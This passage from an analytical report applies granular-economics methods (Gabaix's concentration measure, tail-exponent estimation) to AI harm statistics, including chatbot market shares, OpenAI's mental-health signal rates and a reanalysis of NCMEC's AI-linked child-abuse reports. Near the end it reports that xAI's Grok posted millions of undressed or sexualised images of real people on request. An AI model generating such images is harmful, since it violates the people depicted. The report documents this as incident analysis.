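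Shocks also take time to pass from firm to firm. In *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, Mandel and Veetil (2026) simulated a reconstructed network of American buyers and sellers in which new shocks arrive before firms have adjusted to the old ones. Successive adjustments partly cancelled, and output growth fluctuated about a tenth as much as in the usual calculation, which lets the economy settle after every shock. Granular shocks would then explain very little of actual volatility. This result depends on how markets clear, because earlier models in which unsold stock piles up found that slow adjustment amplifies shocks. Delay matters less for a harm rate, because the harm a giant deployment causes in a month counts in full toward that month's total, at least when people notice it promptly.

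### Whether large firms are steadier

The 12 percent volatility in Gabaix's prediction comes from Compustat, a database of listed companies that includes their sales abroad. *Revisiting the Origins of Business Cycles With the Size-Variance Relationship* (Yeh, 2025) instead used census records of all American employers and found that large firms are less volatile than small ones. The firms that weigh most in the total are therefore the steadiest, so the granular hypothesis explains 15 percent of American fluctuations. If every firm had 12 percent volatility, it would explain about 35 percent, according to *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?* (Yeh, 2021).

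Yeh's published abstract calls the 15 percent a lower bound, while the 2021 account calls it a maximum. A still earlier version, *Are firm-level idiosyncratic shocks important for U.S. aggregate volatility?* (2017), puts the maximum at 16 percent of the variation in aggregate sales growth. It is safest to treat 15 percent as an estimate that depends on the model rather than a bound in either direction. The 2021 account defines volatility as a standard deviation. If its 35 and 15 percent are ratios of standard deviations, like the French 80 percent, they correspond to about 12 and 2 percent of the variance, and the 35 percent resembles Gabaix's third only by coincidence.

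Fontanelli, Napoletano and Secchi (2025), in *Rethinking volatility scaling in firm growth*, replied using about 1.7 million yearly observations of French manufacturers from 2000 to 2019. They split the observations by sales into groups with equal numbers of observations and measured how widely growth rates varied within each group. Below about €350,000 in sales, a firm ten times as large as another is only a third as volatile, which is what full diversification would produce. Above that threshold, it is still 83 to 89 percent as volatile. The median firm in the sample sold around €700,000 to €800,000 a year, so most firms are above the threshold.

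Earlier studies fitted one slope to all firms, usually with volatility proportional to size to the power −0.2. For a firm with €3.5 billion in sales, ten thousand times the threshold, that slope implies 16 percent of the volatility of a firm at the threshold, while the French slopes imply 48 to 63 percent. A calculation based on the single slope would therefore understate the volatility of firms this large by a factor of three to four. Moran and colleagues also found that the largest listed American firms are more volatile than the overall slope implies.

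The French result restores part of the granular effect, but the slope alone doesn't show how much, because the size of the swings in the total depends on how volatile the largest firms are, and a curve can flatten at high or low volatility. Fontanelli and colleagues also caution that their slopes depend on the cutoff, which they chose for illustration.

France may also differ from the United States. In the model that Fontanelli and colleagues propose, volatility flattens because large firms aren't reliably the most productive ones. If they were, volatility would keep falling with size at the full diversification rate. The rank correlation between size and productivity averages only about 0.17 in their data, and other research finds a closer match in the United States. If the model is right, volatility could keep falling up to larger firm sizes there, and Yeh's lower share could be correct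 for American firms but not for French ones.

Di Giovanni and colleagues directly measured how much French firms' sales to individual countries fluctuate. The standard deviation averaged 23 percent across all firm-country pairs and 13 percent across the hundred largest. The 13 percent figure is close to Gabaix's 12 percent, although a firm's sales to a single country probably fluctuate more than its total sales.

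### What to do with extreme years

Some of the growth rates in Gabaix's data are misleading. When AT&T spun off two businesses in 1996, its workforce shrank much more than its sales, so its sales per employee appeared to grow by 39 percent. To stop such events from dominating the results, Gabaix capped every firm's deviation from average growth at 20 percent in either direction. He reported that the choice of cap made little difference.

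*Debunking the granular origins of aggregate fluctuations* (Dosi, Napoletano and colleagues, 2018) found that removing the cap altogether weakens the result. With Gabaix's own capped series, the regression explained 43 percent of the variance in GDP growth. Without the cap, it explained 17 percent. When Dosi and colleagues also compared each firm with the average of all listed firms instead of the top 100, it explained 7 percent, and the large-firm shocks were no longer statistically significant. Some of that 7 percent may be due to past GDP growth, which the regression also includes. Dosi and colleagues find it paradoxical that productivity shocks to large firms seem to matter only if the most extreme shocks are first removed.

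They overstate how drastic the cap was. They say Gabaix capped growth at the 20th and 80th percentiles, which would alter 40 percent of the observations, but he capped deviations at 20 percent. If growth followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 percent, that would alter about a tenth of them. The error doesn't affect their comparison, because they took the capped series from Gabaix's website. But in an uncapped series, AT&T's reorganisation appears as a huge gain in productivity, so a poor fit could reflect bad measurement as well as a weak effect. AI harm data need the same care, because Amazon's million reports to NCMEC would look like an enormous shock in any uncapped series.

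Dosi and colleagues then replaced productivity with investment. The regression explained 5 percent of the variance when extreme values were capped and 18 percent with no cap and the wider average, and the investment shocks were significant. They conclude that large firms move the economy mainly through demand, since one firm's investment spending is another firm's sales. The 18 percent is still far below Gabaix's figures. A large firm may also cut investment because it expects a recession.

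In Canada, too, the results depended on which variable was measured. Leung and colleagues studied 86 manufacturing industries from 2000 to 2012 and found that shocks to large firms explained 23 to 46 percent of the variation in output and 13 to 37 percent in investment. They could not reach a conclusion about employment. The ranges are wide because they calculated the common shock in different ways, including as an average over all firms in an industry and as an average over only the largest. These figures describe single industries, where one firm can make up a much larger share of the total than in a whole economy.

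### A test on the units inside firms

Moran and colleagues tested the mathematics within firms, using the idea that large companies stay volatile because a few business units dominate them. The model gives two ways to estimate the units' tail exponent, and the results should agree. The first uses how slowly average volatility falls as firms get larger, and gives 1.25. The second uses how often a firm is far more volatile than others of its size, as it would be if one unit made nearly all its sales.

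Among 24,233 listed American companies, the second estimate of the exponent was about 4.6, while the model requires a value between 1 and 2. With an exponent of 1.25, about one in 18 firms above a given relative volatility would also be above ten times that volatility. With 4.6, only about one in 40,000 would be. Companies that depend heavily on one or two units are therefore much scarcer than the model implies.

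This result rejects an explanation of volatility within firms, but not the claim that large firms move a whole economy, because economists can measure firm sizes and compute h without inferring anything from the tail of volatility. It is still a warning, because both applications assume that the parts fluctuate independently, and Moran and colleagues suspect that this assumption is why the explanation failed within firms. In their data, larger firms' growth is more correlated with the growth of the whole economy, and also with the growth of other firms of similar size. For a whole economy, σh is then least reliable for the firms with the most weight. The total would swing more than σh predicts, and part of that swing would come from causes that the large firms share.

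### Which conditions held

The heavy tail of sizes is the best supported of the four conditions for a few units to drive an aggregate, with exponents near 1 in both the United States and France. Volatility must also not fall too fast with size, and this condition holds for large firms. If the size exponent is 1.06, volatility must fall more slowly than size to the power 0.47. Small French firms break this limit, but they have little weight in the aggregate. Even the older estimate of 0.2 for American firms is well within the limit. Yeh disagrees with Fontanelli and colleagues about how large the granular effect is, but both sides accept that it exists.

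Firms grew only partly independently of one another. Nearly all the variation in a single firm's growth is specific to that firm, but the small correlations that remain between firms produce most of the firm-specific variance in the French total.

Treating firms' shares of sales as constant is reasonable over one year but not over many. Di Giovanni and colleagues applied the same 17 years of shocks to the sales shares of different years. With shares from early in the period, the standard deviation of the firm-specific part of sales growth was about 50 percent of that of total sales growth. Changing only the shares to those from the end of the period raised it to about 85 percent. *Large Firm Dynamics and the Business Cycle* (Carvalho and Grassi, 2019) models an economy whose volatility changes over time as its large firms grow and shrink.

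The table puts the main estimates on a common footing, as far as the sources allow.

| Estimate | Firms covered | Published figure | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabaix | 100 largest listed, US | adjusted R² of 0.24 to 0.48 | 24–48% |
| Dosi and colleagues, productivity, no cap, wider average | listed, US | R² of 0.07 | at most 7% |
| Yeh | all employers, US | 15% of fluctuations | 15%, or 2% if a ratio of standard deviations |
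| Di Giovanni and colleagues, all firm-specific shocks | 1.6 million, France | 80% of the standard deviation | 64% |
| Di Giovanni and colleagues, direct effect only | 1.6 million, France | 21% of the standard deviation | 4% |

In the United States, the granular share, meaning the part of economy-wide fluctuations attributed to shocks at individual large firms, fell by at least half when the data covered all employers instead of only listed firms. In France, the total contribution of firm-specific shocks was higher in complete records, but only about a fifteenth of it was attributed to the direct effect of firms' own shocks. A first estimate of how much the largest AI deployments affect a harm rate will probably also rely on the few companies that publish data, and it could change just as much once the other companies publish theirs.

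## Measuring how concentrated AI use is

To measure concentration, a regulator needs a list of units and the size of each. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on what the regulator counts as a unit and how it measures use.

### Choosing the unit and the measure of use

Concentration can be measured across users, customer firms, deployments, underlying models, or providers (companies that offer models). The formula σh assumes that shocks to different units are independent, so the best unit is the widest group that a single change would reach. A changed filter usually reaches one deployment, while a new version of a model reaches every deployment that runs on it. The account is the unit for measuring how far one abuser could move a count of misuse.

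Merging units never lowers h, because the square of the sum of two shares is at least as large as the sum of their squares. If each deployment runs on one model and each model belongs to one provider, h can only stay the same or rise when moving from deployments to models to providers. A claim that AI use is concentrated therefore means little unless it specifies which level is measured.

The unit of use has to match the denominator of the harm rate. If the rate is per conversation, the shares must be shares of conversations, or σh will describe a different rate. Minutes of use may suit a harm such as dependence on a chatbot, and miles suit crashes. Spending is a poor substitute for these measures because prices differ. A provider that charges businesses ten times as much as its rival for the same amount of text has ten times the revenue at equal use.

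Suppose ten chatbots handle 100, 40, 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 million conversations a month, or 200 million in all. The largest has 50 percent of use and the top three have 80 percent. The squared shares add up to 0.307, so h is 0.55 and the effective number is 3.3. Now suppose the chatbots with 100, 20, 12 and 8 million conversations run on one model and the other six run on another. The two models have 70 and 30 percent of use, so h is 0.76 and the effective number is 1.7.

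Published figures often give only the top few shares, but a regulator can still calculate upper and lower limits for h. The squared shares of the unlisted units add up to at most their combined share times the largest share any one of them could have. In the example, the squares of the top three shares add up to 0.30. The other seven chatbots have 20 percent between them, and none can exceed the third-placed chatbot's 10 percent, so their squares add at most 0.02. The total is therefore between 0.30 and 0.32, and h, its square root, is between 0.55 and 0.57.

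### Three ways to estimate the tail exponent

A regulator needs the tail exponent ζ only to predict how h would change as more deployments enter a market, or to guess h when the deployment sizes are unknown.

Under a power law, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a unit's size to the minimum size averages 1/ζ. The *Hill estimator* therefore estimates ζ as one divided by the average logarithm in the data, with a standard error of about ζ/√n for n units. For the ten chatbots, with a minimum of 2 million, the logarithms average 1.55, so the estimate is 0.65 with a standard error of 0.20. (Some versions of the formula leave the smallest unit out of the count, which gives 0.58.) Raising the minimum to 5 million leaves seven chatbots and increases the estimate to 0.88, a change of more than one standard error.

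A second method fits a straight line to the logarithm of each unit's rank against the logarithm of its size, and takes the steepness of the line as ζ. *Rank-1/2* (Gabaix and Ibragimov, 2009) showed that this estimate is too low in small samples, and that subtracting 1/2 from every rank removes most of the error. The correction works because, under a power law, the expected logarithm of the t-th largest size falls linearly as the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(t−1) grows, and ln(t−1/2) follows that sum more closely than ln t does. For n units, the uncorrected estimate is too low by a fraction of about (ln n)²/(4n), or 8 percent for 50 units. In the paper's simulations with 50 units and a true exponent of 1, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.92 and the corrected one 1.01.

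For the ten chatbots, the plain regression gives an exponent of 0.60 and the corrected one gives 0.74. The line fits very well, with an R² of 0.97, but the standard error of 0.04 that ordinary regression software would report is far too small. The software treats the points as independent, although each unit's rank depends on the sizes of the others. Gabaix and Ibragimov's formula, ζ√(2/n), gives a standard error of 0.33. Gabaix applies the same correction to the exponent of 1.03 for American cities, which raises its standard error from 0.01 to 0.11.

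The regression needs twice as many units as the Hill estimator for the same precision. For example, estimating an exponent near 1 with a standard error of 0.1 takes 200 units with the regression and 100 with the Hill estimator. Listing the same deployments once for every month is not a sound way to reach these numbers, because successive months are not independent. When Gabaix and Ibragimov simulated series in which each value included 80 percent of the previous one, the plain regression on 50 values gave an average estimate of 1.37 for a true exponent of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.52.

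Neither method tests whether the sizes follow a power law at all. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, built a procedure that does:

1. Try each possible minimum size, estimate the exponent above it, and keep the minimum for which the fitted curve lies closest to the data. Closeness here is the largest gap between the actual and the fitted cumulative distribution.
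2. Generate a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fit each one in the same way, and count how often its gap is larger than the real one. If this happens in 10 percent of cases or fewer, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal, by calculating under which of them the data would be more probable and whether the difference could be due to chance.

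Clauset and colleagues advise caution with any exponent estimated from fewer than about 50 units. In their hardest test case, locating the minimum size well took about 1,000 units above that minimum. Ten chatbots are therefore far too few to establish ζ, although they are enough to compute h exactly.

Two mistakes with this method could mislead a reader of AI statistics. The first is confusing two exponents. Clauset and colleagues report α, which equals Gabaix's ζ + 1 and is unrelated to his α for volatility. An exponent of 2.1 in their notation is 1.1 in Gabaix's, and a reader who confuses the two will think the average settles at the ordinary rate when it settles very slowly. The second is using the continuous formula on small whole numbers, such as incidents per deployment. Clauset and colleagues found that it fails badly on such data. On artificial counts with a true ζ of 1.5, it returned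 3.46, while the version for whole numbers returned 1.49.

An older method is to plot a histogram of sizes on logarithmic axes and fit a line to it. When Clauset and colleagues tried this on artificial data with a ζ of 1.5, they got an estimate of 0.39, with a reported error of only 0.05. A ζ of 0.39 would mean that one deployment always keeps a sizeable share of the market however many others join, which is not true when ζ is 1.5.

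### When a lognormal passes for a power law

A lognormal is curved on logarithmic axes, but it can bend so gently that a short stretch looks like the straight line of a power law. At any size, the lognormal's density falls as steeply as that of a power law whose exponent is ln(size / median size) divided by the variance of ln(size). If that variance is 4, the local exponent is about 1.0 at 50 times the median and 1.55 at 500 times. A handful of deployments in that range is too few to show the bend.

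Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all above the same minimum. All three samples looked roughly straight on a log-log plot. With 100 values or fewer, their test on average did not reject a power law for any of the three, even though two came from other distributions. If a short list of AI deployments passes the test, that is therefore only weak evidence of a power law.

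There is some reason to expect firm sizes in a young market to follow a lognormal distribution. Gabaix explains that if all firms have the same average growth rate and volatility, their sizes approach a lognormal that spreads out over time. A power law emerges if something also stops firms from shrinking below a minimum size.

Whether sizes follow a power law or a lognormal matters less for h than how widely they vary. If a thousand deployments follow a lognormal exactly, and the logarithm of size has a variance of 4, the largest has about 10 percent of use and the effective number is about 48. These figures are close to the 13 percent and 34 that Zipf's law gives. If the variance is 1, the effective number rises to about 380. A regulator therefore can't conclude from a power-law test alone whether a few deployments dominate a market.

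The distinction does matter when estimating the chance of sizes larger than any yet seen. Clauset and colleagues warn that two curves can fit the same data equally well but give enormously different chances of a much larger value.

### Three measures of the chatbot market

Consumer chatbots have the best published figures, but these disagree. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received 55.7 percent of traffic to generative AI websites in October 2026, Gemini 24.2 percent and Claude 11.5 percent, as 林 reported in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (2026). Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, put ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market at 46.4 percent at the end of May, a drop Hale covered in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). Yet Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had 61 billion of the 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite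 Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

| Measure | ChatGPT's share | h | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant apps, May 2026 (Sensor Tower) | 46.4% | 0.55–0.56 | 3.2–3.3 |
| Web traffic, October 2026 (Similarweb) | 55.7% | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| Web and app sessions, six chatbots, September 2026 (Graphite) | 81% | 0.81–0.83 | 1.4–1.5 |

The ranges in the table cover every way the unlisted chatbots could divide the rest. With a volatility of 20 percent, the aggregate would swing by 11 percent a year on the first measure, 12 percent on the second and 16 or 17 percent on the third. The largest effective number is more than twice the smallest, but the largest swing is only about 50 percent larger than the smallest, because the effective number depends on the square of h.

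The differences in coverage don't fully explain the gap. ChatGPT's share is 56 percent on the web and 46 percent in apps, and no average of the two can reach 81 percent. Graphite covers only six services, but that isn't enough to explain the gap either, because dropping every website outside Similarweb's top three would raise ChatGPT's share only to 61 percent. People who have several chatbots on their phones may open ChatGPT much more often than the others, which would raise its share of sessions but not its share of users. The firms' estimation methods may also differ.

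Concentration would look different again if measured by user counts. ChatGPT has 2.3 times Gemini's web traffic, but the two look similar in size by when they passed a billion monthly users, which was June 2026 for ChatGPT and August for Gemini. Anyone who opens Gemini once a month counts as a monthly user. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in July, and OpenAI declined to give an up-to-date monthly figure, according to 林.

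None of these measures covers a whole provider. Similarweb omits mobile apps, and much of Gemini's use comes through Android phones. The count of a billion Gemini users also excludes AI Mode in Google's search engine, which has more than a billion monthly users, and the Gemini features in Gmail and Google Docs. Adding the counts would overstate Google's reach, because an unknown number of people use more than one of these products. Leaving out the other products is correct when a harm depends on the chat app's own filters, but it understates Google's weight when the fault is in a model that all of Google's products might share.

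These market shares cover too few chatbots to estimate a tail exponent for AI deployments. Similarweb's and Sensor Tower's figures name three chatbots and Graphite's cover six, but a usable estimate needs at least 50 deployments measured in the same way. An exponent near 1, as found for firms and cities, is a plausible starting guess, but the chatbot figures don't confirm it.

### Customer firms and open models

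We can tell almost nothing about how concentrated business use is from the number of customers alone. According to CTV News, OpenAI has said that its models reach more than two million businesses. If all two million used the models equally, h would be 0.0007. If their use followed Zipf's law exactly, the largest customer would account for 6.6 percent of it and the effective number would be 138. With an exponent of 1.5, the effective number would be about 39,000.

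To choose among these, a regulator would need to know how much text each large customer processes. Providers have this data because they bill by the amount of text, measured in tokens. Even the top ten customers' shares would narrow the range greatly, using the same method as for the ten invented chatbots. The regulator couldn't use rival providers' shares of spending instead, because a provider with a small share of the market could still depend on a single customer.

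Anyone can download and run the files of an open model. Platforms such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing these models, count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with millions of users, and an automated system may download the same file every day. A heavy tail in downloads is therefore no evidence of a heavy tail in use. A few popular models could also have more effect than their own downloads suggest, if many other models on the site are modified copies of them.

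### The heaviest users

A single user almost never noticeably changes a large deployment's total. Even if only one in a thousand of a chatbot's billion users showed any sign of distress, that would be a million people. Heavy users still matter because the risk per conversation may rise with use.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents a study of emotional use that OpenAI and MIT published in March 2025. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the study had troubling findings about heavy users, though some people at OpenAI considered it too small and not rigorously designed. If heavy users face a higher risk per conversation, averaging that risk over conversations will give a higher figure than averaging it over users.

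Published figures on heavy use leave its share of total use very uncertain. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 percent use it for more than three hours without a break, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's first report on teenage use. The account doesn't state the period over which the 2 percent was measured. Assuming exactly 15 minutes and 2 percent, three-hour sessions would make up 24 percent of all teenage use if those teenagers had one every day, but less than 1 percent if they had one a month.

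Subscriptions are an even rougher guide. In February 2026, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). If all subscribers used it weekly, they made up about 6 percent of weekly users. They would account for 23 percent of messages if they sent, on average, five times as many as a nonpaying user, and 54 percent if they sent twenty times as many.

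The distribution of detected misuse also depends on what the company looks for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. A ranking of accounts by detected misuse from that time would have left out the users in distress. Bans distort such rankings too, because an abuser who opens a new account after every ban appears as many light offenders instead of one heavy one. As a result, h is too low when computed from accounts.

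### How ChatGPT's size turns small percentages into large numbers

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the two groups, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so each 0.15 percent group came to about 1.2 million people. Platformer calculated that the 0.07 percent came to 560,000.

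By November 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview with the head of the consumer product. If the percentages have stayed the same, 840,000 people a week now show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Both counts would have risen by half through user growth alone. If a companion app had a million weekly users who were ten times as likely as ChatGPT's to show suicidal signs, 15,000 of them would do so each week, which would barely change a national count.

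These figures are weekly, so they don't measure how many people are affected in a year. If the same 1.8 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.8 million, and if they were different people each week, it would be about 94 million. The actual number must be somewhere in this range, but finding it would require following accounts over time.

The percentages are uncertain. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of real cases. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.07 percent of all other users. If 0.10 percent of users are real cases, it will flag 0.15 percent, and nearly half of the flags will be false alarms. At ChatGPT's size, the difference between 0.10 and 0.15 percent is 600,000 people a week. The percentages could also be too low, because OpenAI later acknowledged that warning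 signs can be spread over many messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

The message figures can't settle the matter. For suicidal signs, OpenAI's user figure counts only explicit indicators, while its message figure of 0.05 percent also counts implicit ones, so dividing one by the other would mix two definitions. The descriptions match more closely for emotional attachment, where 0.03 percent of messages were flagged. Flagged users in that category sent, on average, one flagged message for every five messages of any kind sent by the average user, compared with one for every seven for psychosis or mania.

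OpenAI also estimates in its post that an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, cut the share of responses that fell short of its own guidelines in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent. Clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. But if the estimate is right and all chatbots had started from the same rate, this one update would have lowered the rate across the whole market by 30 percent using Sensor Tower's 2026 shares as weights, 36 percent using Similarweb's and 53 percent using Graphite's.

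## Recalculating published figures without the largest contributor

A regulator who has a pooled figure but no full list of contributors' sizes can still test whether one contributor largely determines it. In a *leave-one-out check*, the regulator removes the largest contributor, recalculates the level and the trend, and compares both with the original. If they barely change, the figure describes many contributors. If most of the figure disappears, it mainly described the removed contributor, and the regulator needs to find out what that contributor was counting.

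To recalculate a rate without the largest contributor, an analyst has to remove its use as well as its harmful events. In the earlier example, the largest deployment has 90 percent of a country's use and a harm rate of 5 per million, while the small deployments have a rate of 55. Removing the largest deployment raises the country's rate from 10 to 55. A regulator who subtracted its harmful conversations but left its use in the denominator would get 5.5 and wrongly conclude that the small deployments were safe. To recalculate a trend, an analyst has to remove the contributor from every year, including the years when it was small.

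A total normally drops somewhat when its largest contributor is removed. Under Zipf's law, the largest of 300 contributors accounts for 16 percent of the total, and the largest of 20 accounts for 28 percent. A much bigger drop means that the contributor stands out even for a heavy-tailed population. Recalculating can reveal such a contributor, but it doesn't correct the published figure, because the total without that contributor is too low if its harm is real.

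### Amazon's share of the AI-linked reports

NCMEC keeps a separate count of child sexual abuse reports linked to generative AI. In July 2025, The New York Times put this count at 485,000 for the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 for all of 2024. According to the newspaper's breakdown, as relayed by Pfefferkorn, Amazon filed 380,000 of the reports, OpenAI filed 75,000, and everyone else filed about 30,000. Amazon's share was 78 percent and OpenAI's 15 percent, so the effective number of reporters was just under 1.6.

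Excluding Amazon reduces the count to 105,000 reports, of which OpenAI accounts for 71 percent. If OpenAI is also excluded, 30,000 reports remain, or 6 percent of the original figure.

These remainders are much less certain than the total. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gives 440,419 reports for the same six months, which is less than Amazon's and OpenAI's reports combined. OpenAI confirms that it filed 75,027 reports, but it may not have marked all of them as AI-linked. Subtracting Amazon's 380,000 from NCMEC's total leaves only 60,000. The other total is 10 percent higher than NCMEC's, but the remainder it leaves is 74 percent higher.

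Amazon's AI unit filed 1.1 million reports in 2025, which was 73 percent of the AI-linked total but only 5 percent of the 21.3 million reports that NCMEC received on all subjects. Meta filed nearly 11 million of the 21.3 million, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. A contributor can therefore dominate one category but have little effect on the overall total.

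### How fast the other reports grew

Growth is harder to recalculate, because nobody has published how many of Amazon's reports in 2024 had an AI link. Pfefferkorn notes that the company's AI unit filed 30,759 reports of all kinds that year, so the number is at most 30,759. The figure for 2025 is also uncertain. Subtracting Amazon's reports leaves about 400,000, but NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the rest into categories that add up to only about 330,000.

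| Reports with an AI link | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 67,000 | 1.5 million | 22-fold |
| Without Amazon, if none of its 2024 reports had an AI link | 67,000 | 330,000–400,000 | 5- to 6-fold |
| Without Amazon, if all of them did | 36,000 | 330,000–400,000 | 9- to 11-fold |

Amazon accounts for about three quarters of the increase, but reports from everyone else still grew at least fivefold. AI-linked reports had already risen from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, a 14-fold increase that could be as little as 8-fold without Amazon.

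The choice of base period affects the growth figure as much as the choice of companies does. NCMEC compared the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2024, when it received 6,835 AI-linked reports, which gives a 64-fold increase. But if 67,000 reports arrived in all of 2024, about 60,000 came in the second half. Companies other than Amazon filed between 29,000 and 60,000 of those, and between 60,000 and 105,000 in the first half of 2025. Their reports may have more than tripled between those two half-years, or not grown at all.

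### What Amazon was reporting

Companies mark an AI link by ticking a single box labelled "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form. Amazon ticked it for files found in its training data, although it said none of them were AI-generated. Its software compared each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images of real victims and reported any close enough match, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon removed the files before training.

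Amazon later wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley that human reviewers had confirmed abuse material in 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports, or 0.4 percent (Amazon, 2026). The company retracted the rest. Subtracting the retracted reports from NCMEC's 2025 total leaves about 406,000, nearly the same as removing all of Amazon's reports.

The reports were highly concentrated, but that is not evidence that harm was. Amazon says it knows of no case in which its models generated abuse material, and the million reports don't contradict that claim because they concern training data, not model output. A company that trained on the same data without scanning it would have filed no reports.

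### What the other reports contain

| AI-linked reports in 2025, without Amazon's AI unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Users applying AI to an existing abuse file, with no text prompt | 145,000 |
| An AI link, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
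| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation by chat | 3,000 |
| In no listed category | about 70,000 |

NCMEC combines three of these rows into 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse material, which is 12 percent of the original 1.5 million. Most of these reports come from the row of 145,000. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) describes that row as users who "alter or manipulate" a file, while its page on generative AI describes it as using AI "to engage or alter" one. If engaging includes merely uploading a file to a chatbot, some of these reports involve no new image. The clearest category has only 7,000 reports, less than half a percent of the 1.5 million.

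Before NCMEC published this breakdown, some commentators had underestimated the number of reports from companies other than Amazon. Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated abuse material were very low in volume, after NCMEC's Fallon McNulty told Bloomberg that these companies had sent AI-related reports in "really, really small volumes". Several hundred thousand reports is a small volume only in comparison with Amazon's reports or the 21.3 million total. McNulty also said that the other companies had filed only "a handful of reports" about training data, whereas NCMEC now lists more than 12,000.

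The box on the form also misses cases. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000 files that way. Removing Amazon corrects a large overcount but not this undercount.

The reports are still concentrated after removing Amazon. xAI filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and OpenAI filed 75,000 in the first half of that year. If all of these had an AI link, the two companies account for more than half of the remaining reports.

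### Who caused the confusion

NCMEC blames Amazon for submitting reports with too little information for anyone to act on. The reports gave no suspect or location and, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn, didn't include the file or its fingerprint. NCMEC also told the Senate committee that an Amazon representative had described the company's systems as intentionally designed not to keep information about the content or the user. NCMEC says it learned of the false alarms only in January 2026. It is modernising its reporting form, but argues that the usefulness of even a better form depends on what companies choose to enter.

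Amazon says it warned NCMEC when it set up the reporting channel in 2024 that the reports would lack actionable detail because the data came from third parties, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. It used a separate account so that these reports would not dilute its other reports. But after the Senate inquiry, Amazon found web addresses for some of the confirmed material, which weakens its claim that it had no more detail to provide.

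Pfefferkorn faults both NCMEC and Amazon. NCMEC had known since at least February 2025 that companies ticked the box for different reasons, yet it offered no breakdown when it announced the half-year figures that September. A senior NCMEC official said the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm". Amazon could have prevented the misunderstanding with a few sentences about where its reports came from. The New York Times had corrected its story after a day to say that the 485,000 reports covered both AI-generated material and attempts to create it. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that this was still wrong, because most of the reports involved neither.

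The next annual figure could mislead in the opposite direction. Amazon now has people review detections before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. If Amazon files a few thousand reports in 2026 and reports from everyone else double to 800,000, the total will fall by nearly half.

### Grok's images

In the winter of 2025–26, a single deployment produced most of the harmful output that researchers could count. xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to users from its account on the social network X. From late December, users asked it to undress people in photos or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared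 with 311,762 in the nine days before.

The best comparison with other services comes from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who followed Grok's posts for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* reports that she found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour from Grok, while the other top five websites averaged 79. It is unclear whether 79 is the figure for each site or for all five together, and Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, is similarly ambiguous. Grok dominates on either reading. If the five sites made 79 images an hour between them, Grok's share was 98.8 percent and the effective number of sources is 1.0. If each made 79, for a total of 395, Grok's share was 94.4 percent and the effective number is 1.1.

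These shares leave out smaller websites, private apps and models that people run on their own computers, but they would have had to produce at least another 6,300 images an hour to bring Grok's share down to half. ChatGPT has far more users than Grok, so size alone doesn't explain Grok's lead. Bloomberg found that ChatGPT refused to put real people in sexualised clothing, whereas Grok allowed it, cost nothing and published the results to a large audience.

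### How many of the images were sexualised

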